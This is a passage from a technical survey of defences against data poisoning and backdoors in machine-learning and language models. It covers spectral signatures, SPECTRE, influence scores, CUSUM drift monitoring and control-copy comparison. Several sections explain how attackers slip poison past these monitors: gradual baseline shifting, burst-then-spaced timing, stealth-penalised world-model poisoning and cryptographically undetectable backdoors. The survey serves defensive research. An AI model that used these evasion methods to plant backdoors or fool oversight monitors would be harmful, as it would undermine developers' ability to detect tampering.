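Spectral signatures fail when clean data has more variance along some other direction than the poison creates along its own. Suppose the deer photographs also differ in how dark the background is, with a variance of 9 along that direction. Because 9 is more than the 2.7 along the poison's direction, step 4 picks the background direction, and step 6 removes deer with unusual backgrounds and keeps the poison.

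SPECTRE, which Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, developed to fix this, rescales the features before looking for outliers. It first reduces the features to a smaller number of dimensions, then estimates the mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ of the clean records alone. (The covariance records how much the features vary in each direction.) The estimate is robust, meaning that a small share of corrupted records can't distort it much. Each feature vector h then becomes

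h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2) (h − μ̂)

After this step, known as whitening, the clean records have a variance of about 1 in every direction, and the poison stands out again. The final score combines a record's total distance from the mean with its distance along the most variable directions, because poison may occupy one direction or several.

Hayase and colleagues tested the three methods on images of trucks that were marked with a single coloured pixel and labelled "deer". The table gives the attack success rate after filtering and retraining. In the last row, the attacker used two different pixels, each on half of the poisoned images, to spread the poison over more directions.

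| Poisoned images | No filter | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| 500, two pixels | 98.7% | 91.4% | 90.1% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the two older filters made the attack stronger. They removed real deer images and left the poison, which then made up a larger share of the class. Both the whitening and the robust covariance estimate matter. Against another attack with 250 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed 248. It removed 105 when it whitened with the ordinary covariance, which includes the poison, and 2 without whitening.

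Later tests of SPECTRE were less favourable. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) also used CIFAR-10, but with a different network. In its first setting, with 1.5% of the training set poisoned, the undefended model classified 19.9% of triggered images correctly, and SPECTRE raised this only to 20.2%. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on data that an algorithm had compressed into a few synthetic images. It worked well in some cases on photographs of house numbers, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on another image set, STL10.

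Attackers can also make the features of poisoned records resemble those of clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) placed 100 poisoned images among 800 and used spectral signatures to flag 135. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images were poisoned, even though the testers had specified which class to examine. All three detectors depend on a gap in feature space between poisoned and clean records, and *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) presents attacks designed to remove it.

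### Detectors for language-model data

Most of these experiments used small images, but *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested spectral signatures on CodeBERT and CodeT5, two older language models for program code. The triggers were changed variable names or pieces of code that never run, so the poisoned programs still worked. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

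In two thirds of the scenarios, other settings worked better than the usual ones. In one scenario with 5% poison, the attack succeeded 100% of the time after filtering with the usual settings, but 4.29% of the time after filtering with better ones. The settings include how many directions to use for the score and how much data to remove, and no combination was best against every attack. A developer who doesn't know the attack therefore has to guess, though Le and colleagues found patterns that separate low poison rates from high ones. They also found that a detector's recall was a poor predictor of the attack success rate after retraining, probably because a few missed records can keep a backdoor working.

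Another group of detectors looks at gradients instead of features. The gradient product in the previous section estimates what one training step on a record would do. An influence score estimates how the finished model would change if the record had counted for more in training:

I(z) = −∇L(θ; V)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ; z)

Here z is the record, V is a clean validation set, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by H⁻¹ gives more weight to directions where the loss is flat, because a single record can move the parameters a long way in those directions. A positive score means the record raises the error on V. For a language model, H is far too large to invert, so developers use approximations.

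Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, applied this to models that summarize text. The poisoned summaries reversed the article's sentiment, added abuse, changed facts or introduced demographic bias. The detector fine-tunes a model on the suspect data, ranks every record by the size of its influence on 1,000 clean documents, and checks the highest-ranked records for signs of poisoning, such as a negative summary of a positive article. Across nine models and six datasets, 85% to 92% of the records it flagged were poison. For a 400-million-parameter model, computing the influence scores took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

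The paper's second test is for a model whose training data is unavailable. It makes small changes to the input text that preserve its meaning, then measures how much the model's summaries change. Poisoned models were two to three times as sensitive to these changes as clean ones, and the test identified every poisoned model with no false alarms.

These are good results, but poison made up between 2.5% and 50% of the fine-tuning data. A detector with 90% precision and 90% recall on data that is one-tenth poison flags about 1.1% of clean records. With 250 poisoned documents in 100 million, the same error rates would reduce its precision to about 0.02%.

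Influence scores also miss poisoned records that help the model. In *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built records that improve training, so automatic poison detectors accept them as benign. The harm comes only when the attacker later asks the developer to unlearn them.

### Thin poison in a stream

Feature methods need many poisoned records at once. Suppose a network has 1,000 uncorrelated features, each with a standard deviation of 1 among clean records. A clean record typically lies about 31.6 from the mean, give or take 0.7. A poisoned record displaced by 6 along one direction lies about 32.2 from the mean, which is within the normal range for clean records. The displacement is obvious only if the direction is already known, and finding the direction takes a group of poisoned records.

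In a stream, the developer sees only a window of recent records. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random among 100 million and the window holds 100,000, a window contains 0.25 poisoned documents on average. About 97% of windows contain one or none, so those windows have no group of poisoned documents to find.

A longer window makes the measurement more precise, but it doesn't raise the poisoned share, because poison and clean data grow in proportion. The next table assumes that 0.1% of the stream is poison, again displaced by 6, which raises the variance along the poisoned direction by 3.5%. The third column shows how much that measurement typically varies by chance when the clean data follows a bell curve.

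| Records in window | Poisoned records | Chance variation | Rise ÷ chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.5% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1.4% | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.4% | 7.8 |

This would be enough for a developer who already knew which direction to check. Finding the direction among 1,000 features takes a much longer window, because some direction will always show a large variance by chance. For uncorrelated features with equal spread, a standard result on random data gives a minimum of about d / (εΔ²)² records, where d is the number of features and Δ the displacement. Here that is roughly 770,000 records, 770 of them poisoned. The backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments needed 250 documents, so a similar one would already be in place by then.

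The developer can avoid this by holding back the whole window until the check is complete. The model then stays clean, but its training data is always one window out of date. The developer also has to train a trial copy on the held data, because the current model has not yet learned to respond to the trigger.

Waiting also has limits, because under the formula, poison that is ten times rarer needs a window a hundred times longer. The guarantee for SPECTRE's robust estimate similarly requires a number of records proportional to d²/ε². For 250 documents in 100 million, the window would have to be longer than the stream. Dividing the data is better because it can raise the poisoned share. If all 250 documents come from one group of websites that supplies 10,000 documents, they make up 2.5% of that group. As with testing records source by source, this helps only if the attacker used few sources.

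Once the developer has found a poisoned direction, they can save it and score each new record against it as it arrives. However, every update shifts the features slightly, so the saved direction gradually goes out of date, and a new trigger will have its own direction. Legitimate new data can also look like poison, because records about a new topic in the news also form a group with unusual features.

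*Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* adapts SPECTRE to repeated training, in a system where many clients supply updates from their own data. The main model keeps learning from all clients. In each round, a second "shadow" model starts from scratch and trains only on data from clients that the filter classifies as honest. Starting from scratch keeps it from carrying over backdoors from earlier rounds. The paper proves, for a simplified version of the problem, that this method prevents the shadow model from learning the backdoor. Retraining in every round would make the method far too expensive for large language models.

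### What a detector has to assume

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no detector can find every backdoor without making assumptions about the data or the attack, because a trigger is another feature that predicts a label. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and left the labels alone. Models trained on these pictures then tended to label any picture with a hat as a cat. The altered training set was still entirely plausible, since a real one could include cats wearing hats. An attacker may not even need to alter the training data, because adding a tennis ball to a photograph makes an ordinary ImageNet model more likely to label it "tennis ball".

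This argument uses examples to show what "backdoor" can mean. It doesn't imply that real attacks are hard to find. The detectors in this section work when their assumptions hold. The table lists the main assumptions, based mostly on Khaddaj and colleagues' analysis.

| Assumption | Methods that use it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean records have different features | Spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE | Poison built to have the same features as clean records |
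| The trigger is small | Searches for the smallest change that flips a label | Large, natural triggers such as hats |
| Poison does not improve accuracy on clean data | Tests of how records affect one another in training | Clean-label poison, which may also teach the right answer |
| Useful features appear in more records than the attacker can poison | Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data | Data in which rare features matter |

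Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the model's average output on records with some feature when the training data contains k other records that share it. The strength of the feature is g(k+1) − g(k), the effect of adding one more such record. They prove that the poisoned records are the unique solution to a certain search problem if the trigger is clearly stronger than any other feature with the same number of records, and if a simple linear formula can predict the model's outputs from which records it trained on.

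Solving that problem exactly is impractical, so they approximated it. They trained 100,000 small models on random parts of CIFAR-10 to estimate how much each record affects the others, then removed the records that most often appeared in strongly connected groups. In all eight of their test settings, accuracy on triggered images returned to between 83% and 85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by one to three points. An attacker could violate the assumption only by using a trigger weaker than some natural feature, and that feature would then be a better backdoor than the planted one. But 100,000 training runs are infeasible for a large model, especially one that changes every day.

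Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved something stronger about a more powerful attacker. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it alter any application slightly so that the model approves it. They give two kinds of construction:

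- The first works for any classifier. It builds in a check for a digital signature, and the model changes its answer when the input carries a valid one. Someone who can only query the model has no feasible way to find even one input on which it differs from the original. This assumes that the signatures are secure, and it offers no protection against someone who reads the model's parameters.
- The second withstands full inspection of the parameters and the training data, but it applies only to particular simple models whose first layer consists of random numbers. The company trains honestly on the given data and tampers only with those random numbers. Telling the result from a clean model would require solving problems that cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

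In both cases, the attacker controls the training or its randomness. Someone who only plants records in a stream controls neither, so the proofs do not show that data poisoning is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues say that poisoning would probably not meet their standard for undetectability, because of spectral signatures. Their result matters more to people who download a finished model from a stranger. It has also encouraged work such as *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), which aims to remove backdoors without detecting them.

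Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, has since proved that an attacker can't plant a secret rule for what counts as a trigger if the rule is too hard for the defender to learn and reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned records. If training on those records teaches the model the rule, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training.

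Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed. When the rule depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. Both sides' models did no better than guessing when the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers.

The theorem does not cover clean-label attacks that tailor each input to a secret key. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which a developer unaware of the backdoor would not have. Kaneko tried to get examples from the backdoored model itself, using a tool that searches for text likely to activate the backdoor. This worked as well as having the true examples when the trigger was one or two pieces of text. Triggers that combined three to eight pieces required roughly three times as many examples, and most runs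 failed when the trigger combined ten.

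## Watching the stream for changes over time

Poison too sparse to form a visible group in any one window may still have a small, steady effect on something the developer measures after every batch. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page introduced a method for a similar problem in factories, where a machine slips out of adjustment and makes each part slightly wrong. His method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until the total is too large to be chance.

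### Adding up small deviations

The developer first records a measurement over a stretch of the stream believed to be clean, which gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Each new measurement xₜ then becomes zₜ = (xₜ − μ)/σ, its distance above the norm in standard deviations. The running sum is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

and the developer gets an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a limit h. Subtracting the allowance k at every step keeps ordinary variation from piling up. Because the sum never goes below zero, a long run of good measurements can't build up credit that would hide a later rise.

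Suppose a developer tests a spam filter on the same trusted messages after each update. The error rate normally averages 8.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, and the developer sets k = 0.5 and h = 5. From update 4 on, poisoned data raises the average error by 0.6 points, or 1.5 standard deviations.

| Update | Error rate | z | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.12% | 0.3 | 0 |
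| 2 | 8.44% | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 7.72% | −0.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 8.76% | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 8.32% | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 8.84% | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 8.48% | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 8.56% | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| 9 | 8.64% | 1.6 | 6.0 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the sixth poisoned update. A common rule, which flags any single measurement more than three standard deviations from the mean, would have raised no alarm.

Six steps is also the average delay for a shift of this size, according to *Using ARL (Average Run Length)*, a guide from the statistics software maker JMP. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives matching figures for the shifts that both cover. The last two columns of the next table convert the delays into numbers of poisoned records, using the made-up assumption that every 20 poisoned records in a batch raise the measurement by one standard deviation.

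| Shift, in standard deviations | Average steps to an alarm | Poisoned records per batch | Poisoned records before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.75 | 30 | 173 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 20 | 208 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 10 | 380 |
| 0.25 | 139 | 5 | 695 |
| None | 465 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker who sends a sixth as much poison per batch gets four times as much into the model before the alarm. The bottom row is the average time between false alarms. If the filter updates once a minute, 465 steps is less than eight hours, or about three false alarms a day. This is for a chart that signals on both rises and falls. Signaling only on rises would halve the number of false alarms.

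Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, sets the allowance k to half the shift the developer wants to catch, which gives the shortest delay for a given rate of false alarms. An allowance of 0.5 is therefore best for catching a shift of 1. A shift of 0.25 is smaller than that allowance, so the sum tends to fall even during the attack and reaches h only by chance. For very large shifts, the three-standard-deviation rule is slightly faster than CUSUM, and many factories use both.

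These tables assume that each measurement is independent of the one before. That is doubtful here, because successive versions of a model are nearly identical and their errors on the same test rise and fall together. If measurements are correlated in this way, false alarms will be more frequent than the tables predict, so it is safer to set h by running the chart on a clean stretch of the actual stream.

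### What to measure

Four measurements are easy to collect, and training already produces most of what the first three need:

- The loss on each new batch, taken before the model trains on it, rises when the labels contradict what the model has learned.
- The label mix, such as the share of messages that users mark as spam, shifts under mass mislabelling. An attacker can keep it constant by mislabelling equal numbers in both directions.
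- The gradient norm ‖∇L(θ; B)‖ shows how strongly a batch pulls on the parameters. Many small pulls in the same direction don't raise it.
- The error on a trusted reference set measures actual harm, using records that the attacker can't change. It rises only after the model has learned from some of the poison.

A backdoor may leave all four unchanged, especially if the poison is clean-label. The method is better suited to detecting indiscriminate poisoning, and targeted poisoning if the trusted set covers the subject under attack.

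Tracking more measurements also produces more false alarms. Five independent charts with the settings above would produce one every 93 steps. Separate charts for each data source add more false alarms, but they keep one source's poison from being diluted by clean data from the others.

### Poison or concept drift

An alarm shows that something has changed, but data also changes over time without an attack. Such a change, whether in the data or in what it means, is called concept drift. For example, when a company starts emailing its invoices, the word "invoice" becomes a weaker sign of spam. The spam filter's error rises, just as it would if an attacker had mislabelled invoices.

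The developer has to respond to genuine drift and poisoning in opposite ways. Many streaming systems respond to a drift alarm by replacing the model with one trained on the most recent records. That is right for genuine drift, but if poisoning caused the alarm, the new model learns mostly from poisoned records. If the developer instead discards the new data and the change was genuine, the model keeps using an outdated rule.

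The number of alarms doesn't indicate the cause either. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, flipped labels in a stream of network traffic from internet-connected devices and ran a standard drift detector, which tracks the spacing between a model's errors. With one kind of decision tree, the detector raised 13 alarms on clean data, 13 with 40% of the training labels flipped, and 10 with all of them flipped, even though the tree's accuracy had fallen from 94.2% to 5.8% in the last case. A model that is wrong nearly all the time has a steady error rate, so there is little change to detect.

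Nwokoye and colleagues also checked whether alarms coincided with poisoned records. None did in the label-flipping tests. When they added noise to the data instead, one run had a single match among 24 alarms. The label-flipping result is hard to interpret because every training label was flipped, so any alarm during training would have to coincide with a flipped record. They conclude that a drift alarm is not proof of poisoning.

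### A drift detector built for poisoned streams

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, tried to build a detector that responds to real drift and ignores poisoned records. They distinguish two attacks. In one, the attacker scatters individual corrupted records through the stream, so the model adapts more slowly to real changes. In the other, the poisoned records form a consistent false concept that looks like a new trend, which can trigger a false alarm or cancel out a real change.

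Their detector is a small neural network, a restricted Boltzmann machine, that learns to compress records and reconstruct them. For a record with features x and label y, it produces a reconstruction x̃ and ỹ, and the error is

R = √(‖x − x̃‖² + ‖y − ỹ‖²)

The error is low for records like those the network has learned from. The detector averages it over small batches of 25 to 100 records and fits a line through the recent averages to find their trend. It then uses a Granger test to check whether the earlier trend still helps to forecast the later one, and signals drift if it doesn't.

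The network itself learns from the stream, so poison could change what it treats as normal. Two additions limit this risk. The first reduces the influence of records whose loss is far from that of the rest of the batch. The second gives the network a separate model of noise and a switch for each input, so it can treat a suspicious input as noise and learn nothing from it.

Korycki and Krawczyk tested the detector on twelve streams, six of them artificial, with 1 million to 9.6 million records each. They flipped 5% to 25% of the labels or inserted 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 records each. Each detector they compared decided when to update the same kind of decision tree, and its score reflects how well the tree's accuracy held up. Their published formula for the score measures loss, but they treat higher values as better, so the scores are useful mainly for ranking the detectors.

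With all labels available, the new detector ranked first on every stream. Its average score was 0.82 under label flipping and 0.75 under false concepts, compared with 0.66 and 0.46 for the best of five older detectors. The next table shows what each addition contributed, averaged over the twelve streams and over tests with full and scarce labels.

| Version of the detector | Flipped labels | False concepts |
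|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Reduced influence for unusual records | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Noise model and switches | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Reducing the influence of unusual records helped most against scattered poisoned records, which stand out from their batch, while the noise model helped most against false concepts, whose records resemble one another.

The detector relies on Korycki and Krawczyk's stated assumption that genuine drift becomes more common as the stream goes on, while poison comes in bursts and stays a small share of the data. Their tests satisfied this assumption, since even 100 false concepts came to only 25,000 records, at most 2.5% of a stream. The attacker in the tests also did not adapt to the detector. Under this assumption, poison would look like genuine drift if an attacker raised its share slowly and kept it up, and short bursts of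 genuine change, such as a week of unusual news, would look like an attack.

### When the two cannot be told apart

Improving this kind of detector will not help against some attacks. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) analysed learners that receive a sequence of datasets, called tasks, and limit how far each new task can move the parameters. They asked when the learner's error is guaranteed to approach zero as the number of tasks T grows.

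Their proof of the negative result uses a learner that estimates a single number w*. Each task supplies one noisy reading of it, and the new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and the reading:

wₜ = c wₜ₋₁ + (1 − c)(w* + noise + attack)

Suppose an attacker adds the same amount Δ to every reading of a true value w*. If the learner keeps learning, its average estimate approaches w* + Δ, and if it stops, it keeps some of its initial error. The readings are exactly what an honest stream would supply if the true value were w* + Δ, so a developer can't detect the attack from them alone. A developer who also had some trusted readings could notice the difference between the two sets.

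| Tasks attacked | Form of the attack | Guarantee that the error approaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed share | Moves the average, even by a limited amount | No |
| A fixed share | Noise that averages out, with a variance that grows in proportion to T | No |
| A fixed number, however long the stream | Any kind, of any size | Yes, with task-to-task verification |
| A fixed share | Limited noise that averages out | Yes |

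In the second row, the attacker multiplies the variance of the noise by T, which cancels the reduction from averaging over T tasks. The negative results show that a guarantee is impossible in general, though some of these attacks may still fail.

Task-to-task verification, the defence in the third row, looks for unusually large parameter changes. The difficulty is that a large change has two possible causes: a poisoned task may be pulling a good model away, or a clean task may be pulling a damaged model back. Hu and Duan's score therefore compares the last two changes:

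dₜ = ‖D₁(wₜ − wₜ₋₁) − D₂(wₜ₋₁ − wₜ₋₂)‖

The learner computes the matrices D₁ and D₂ so that the influence of the older model wₜ₋₂ cancels out and the score depends almost entirely on the two latest tasks. If the score is well above its recent average, the learner discards both updates and returns to wₜ₋₂, because the score doesn't identify which task was poisoned.

Hu and Duan proved that, for linear models when only the labels are poisoned, the remaining error is at most proportional to K²/(εT), where K is the number of poisoned tasks, T is the total number of tasks, and ε is the allowed probability of ever discarding a clean task. If the number of poisoned tasks doubles, the same guarantee therefore requires four times as many tasks in total.

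They also tested the method on CIFAR-10 and a similar set of photographs, CIFAR-100, each divided into 100 tasks. They poisoned 10 tasks at random, and the score identified all of them on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed so stable during the attack that it would have given a developer no clear warning, so it can be useful to chart parameter changes as well as accuracy. The exact calculation needs storage that grows with the square of the number of parameters, so a large network would need an approximation.

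### Attackers who take their time

A monitor has to update its baseline as honest data changes, and a patient attacker can exploit this. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) showed how, using a detector that learns what normal traffic on a large computer network looks like and flags departures from it. In the paper's "boiling frog" attack, the attacker adds a little extra traffic, then slightly more before each retraining, so the detector gradually learns to accept levels it would have flagged at the start. The same poison had much less effect on a version of the detector built with robust statistics.

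CUSUM has the same weakness if the developer keeps recalculating the mean. Suppose the developer recalculates it every 50 updates, and each time the attacker raises the measurement by another tenth of a standard deviation. According to JMP's figures, a shift of that size shortens the average time between alarms only from 465 steps to 349. After 2,500 updates, the measurement is five standard deviations above its starting point, and the developer has had about seven alarms instead of the usual five. Keeping the original mean would expose the rise, but harmless drift would set off alarms too. Comparing the measurement with a second system's is one way to get a norm that the attacker can't move.

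The order and timing of poison also affect what a monitor can see. Wang and Chaudhuri assumed that the learner forces every record into a fixed range, so no single record could be extreme, and that the attacker knows this. The attacker works out how much a change to record xᵢ affects a later model wₜ by multiplying the effects of all the updates in between:

∂f(wₜ)/∂xᵢ = ∂f/∂wₜ · ∂wₜ/∂wₜ₋₁ · … · ∂wᵢ₊₂/∂wᵢ₊₁ · ∂wᵢ₊₁/∂xᵢ

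An attacker can use this to choose which positions in the stream to poison. A running sum most easily catches a run of consecutive poisoned records. An early burst followed by evenly spaced poison is harder to catch. If the burst comes while the developer is still measuring the norm, it becomes part of the norm, and the later poison may cause too small a shift to detect quickly. Wang and Chaudhuri did not test their attacks against a monitor of this kind.

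Alarms also come too late if all the visible harm happens in one step. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that first makes the model fragile without noticeably reducing its accuracy, then breaks it with a single batch.

Normally, a batch's gradient points in a similar direction to the gradient on clean validation data, so training on the batch reduces the validation loss. The attacker makes small, bounded changes to the images in earlier batches to steer the parameters towards a point where the two gradients strongly oppose each other. The attacker's calculation also keeps each altered batch's training effect close to that of the original, so that accuracy stays in its usual range.

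Pang and colleagues tested their attack on CIFAR-10, using a network already trained for 20,000 steps. An ordinary poisoned batch reduced its accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%. After 1,000 steps on altered batches, accuracy was still 82.09%, but one more step on an entirely clean batch reduced it to 27.66%. Both tests used gradient clipping, a common safeguard that limits the size of each update. They report that their attack also gets past anomaly detection more easily than ordinary poisoning does.

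The attack lowered accuracy by only about 1.3 points before the final batch, so whether a running sum would have caught the preparation depends on how much accuracy normally varies between updates. Checking each batch before the model trains on it looks more promising. The low-compute version of the negative-impact test does this by comparing these same two gradients. It would probably expose the final batch, but the model would remain fragile and another batch might break it.

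The attacker in these experiments had unusual power, with access to the model's current parameters and control over whole batches. The altered batches made up only 4.76% of the network's training data, but for 1,000 steps the network trained on nothing else.

### Poison made to fit the monitor

*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, June 2026) directly tested poisoned data against a CUSUM detector. The attack targeted world models, which predict what will happen next when a robot or simulated body takes an action. The robot plans by comparing the predicted results of many possible actions. The developer periodically fine-tunes the model on recent experience. In this test, that experience was 5,000 recorded steps, and the attacker could change the recorded outcome of 10% of them.

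The attacker first searches for a slightly wrong world model that would lead the robot to plan badly, then alters the recorded outcomes so that ordinary training pushes the real model towards the wrong one. A penalty keeps each alteration about as large as the model's normal prediction error. The attacker can strengthen this penalty for more stealth or weaken it for more damage.

The detector used a clean copy of the model to predict each recorded outcome and kept a running sum of the prediction errors. The first two rows of the table come from a task in which a robot arm pushes an object, and the third comes from a task in which a simulated human walks.

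| Task | Stealth penalty | AUROC | Poison caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Weak | 0.864 | 40% | 6% |
| Push | Strong | 0.509 | 8% | Not stated |
| Walk | Strong | 0.520 | 10% | 10% |

With the strong penalty, the detector did little better than guessing, which is unsurprising because the attacker had limited the quantity the detector adds up. Trim, which discards the records with the largest errors, made the damage worse. Hu, Sun and Zheng suspect that the poison caused it to remove clean records.

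Stealth also limited the damage. Under settings that put stealth first, the robots' average scores fell by 4% to 25% across twelve tasks. On the push task, the optimised attack lowered the score from 1,784 to 1,641, while a version that altered the records in random directions lowered it to 1,476. The optimised attack did more damage than the random one on most of the other tasks.

The clean and poisoned models were easier to tell apart than the clean and poisoned data. On the push task, the prediction error in use, relative to the size of the true outcome, was 0.080 for the clean model and 0.171 for the poisoned one. On the walking task, it rose only from 0.092 to 0.110. A running sum of prediction errors after the update might therefore catch some poison that the same method misses at intake. By then the robot would already be acting on the poisoned model, and a change in its surroundings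 could also raise the error.

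## Comparing the running system with a control copy

If a monitor learns what is normal from the system under attack, a patient attacker can gradually change that baseline. Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi (2019), in *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword*, proposed using a second copy of the system, kept in controlled conditions, as the baseline instead. They were writing about AI that defends computer networks, and their paper is a policy argument with no experiments.

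### Trust and reliance

In 2019, governments and standards bodies were drafting rules to make people trust AI. Taddeo and colleagues argue that this is the wrong aim in cybersecurity. They define trust as delegating a task with little or no control over how the other party does it, and reliance as delegating a task with some control, including the power to stop it.

Some argue that a good record is not enough reason to trust an AI system, because it doesn't reliably predict the system's future behaviour. A dormant backdoor leaves the record clean. A skilful attack may also change the system's behaviour too little for anyone to notice, as when a face-recognition system misidentifies only people who wear specially made glasses. Even when something visibly goes wrong, the system is so opaque that its operators may not be able to tell whether an attack caused it. Testing in advance can't show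 that the system is trustworthy, because there are far too many possible altered inputs to try.

They conclude that people should still delegate these tasks to AI when it performs them well, but should keep checking it. The dispute is partly over words, since the European Commission's guidelines for "trustworthy AI", which they criticize, also call for human oversight. But whichever word is used, a record of good performance can't rule out a backdoor.

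### What the proposal requires

Taddeo and colleagues set out three requirements:

- Reliable suppliers should develop the model in house, and should collect, curate and validate its training and test data themselves.
- Developers should use adversarial training, in which AI systems attack one another to expose weaknesses. Standards should specify how refined the attacks must be.
- Providers should monitor the deployed system constantly, 24 hours a day, against a clone.

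The control copy, or clone, is the same system running in controlled conditions, rather than a simulation of it. The provider regularly stages realistic attacks on the clone to establish a baseline, then compares the deployed system's behaviour with that baseline. Divergence beyond a set threshold raises an alert. The provider chooses the threshold case by case, according to the security risk.

A very low threshold for divergence between the running system and its control copy could produce too many alarms to handle, and a high one would let attacks through. Taddeo and colleagues suggest that even a 0% threshold, at which any divergence raises an alert, may be practical for systems developed in house with adversarial training. They expect such systems to rarely diverge unless attacked.

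They concede that all this may be too expensive for average commercial products, and that smaller companies may adopt only part of it. For national security and defence, they want all of it adopted. In the Oxford Internet Institute's press release about the paper, *New approach needed for defining AI standards in cybersecurity, say Oxford academics* (2019), Taddeo urged policymakers to follow the recommendations in those fields.

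The in-house requirement is hard to meet for a system that learns from a stream, because attackers can supply some of the data even if the provider collects it directly. If a skilful attack causes only a tiny divergence, the threshold also has to be close to zero, so whether the proposal works depends on how often two unpoisoned copies disagree.

### What the copy learns from

Taddeo and colleagues do not specify whether the clone keeps learning. To compare the options, let f be the running model and c the control copy. Their divergence on N inputs is the share on which they give different answers:

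D = (number of inputs x for which f(x) ≠ c(x)) / N

On inputs with known answers, D, the share of inputs on which the two models disagree, is at least the difference between their error rates. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues proved in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) that it is at most the sum of those rates. Two models that are each wrong on 6% of inputs could therefore disagree on anywhere from 0% to 12% of them.

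A frozen copy stops learning on a fixed date, so no later poison can affect it. But the running model also diverges from it by learning from clean data. If a spam filter's error rate improves from 10% to 7%, it must disagree with its frozen copy on at least 3% of messages. The developer has to either keep raising the level of disagreement that triggers an alarm, which lets more poisoning go undetected, or replace the frozen copy with a recent version that may already be poisoned.

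A control copy trained on the same stream keeps up with legitimate changes in the data, but it also trains on the same poisoned records. If both models learn to let "blue heron invoice" through, they will classify every message containing that phrase the same way. This copy can reveal tampering that affects only the running system, such as an intruder adding records to that system's feed after the stream branches to the two models.

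A control copy fed only vetted data, such as messages that the company's own staff have labelled, can stay clean while the running model learns from everything. One reason not to train the running model on vetted data alone is that careful vetting is slow and covers only a fraction of the stream, while the running model has to recognise spam that appeared the same morning.

A delayed copy learns from the whole stream, but later than the running system. With a delay of 30 days, poison that arrives today can cause the two to disagree for the next 30 days, after which the copy learns from it as well. The delay is useful if other evidence of poisoning turns up during that time, such as complaints from users or a report that a data source was compromised. Without such evidence, the disagreement could also come from accurate news that the copy hasn't learned yet.

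### How often honest copies disagree

Even two copies with identical parameters can give different answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last digits. A server may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is processing at once.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) reports an experiment that sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to an open language model, Qwen3-235B, with random sampling switched off. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of server load, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test on a smaller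 model, the improved version of these routines took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

A 0% threshold can work for a frozen model. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports bit-for-bit identical results when the hardware model, software, number format and division of work between processors all stay the same. Some models that use integer formats were exceptions. Hashing the parameters would reveal tampering with a frozen model with much less computation, but the comparison also checks the software that runs the model.

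Separately trained models disagree far more often. The measurements in the table come from image classifiers, except for the last row, which comes from small networks that predict the properties of molecules and materials.

| Test | What differed between the two training runs | Inputs on which the models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary processor (Bhojanapalli and colleagues) | Nothing | 0% |
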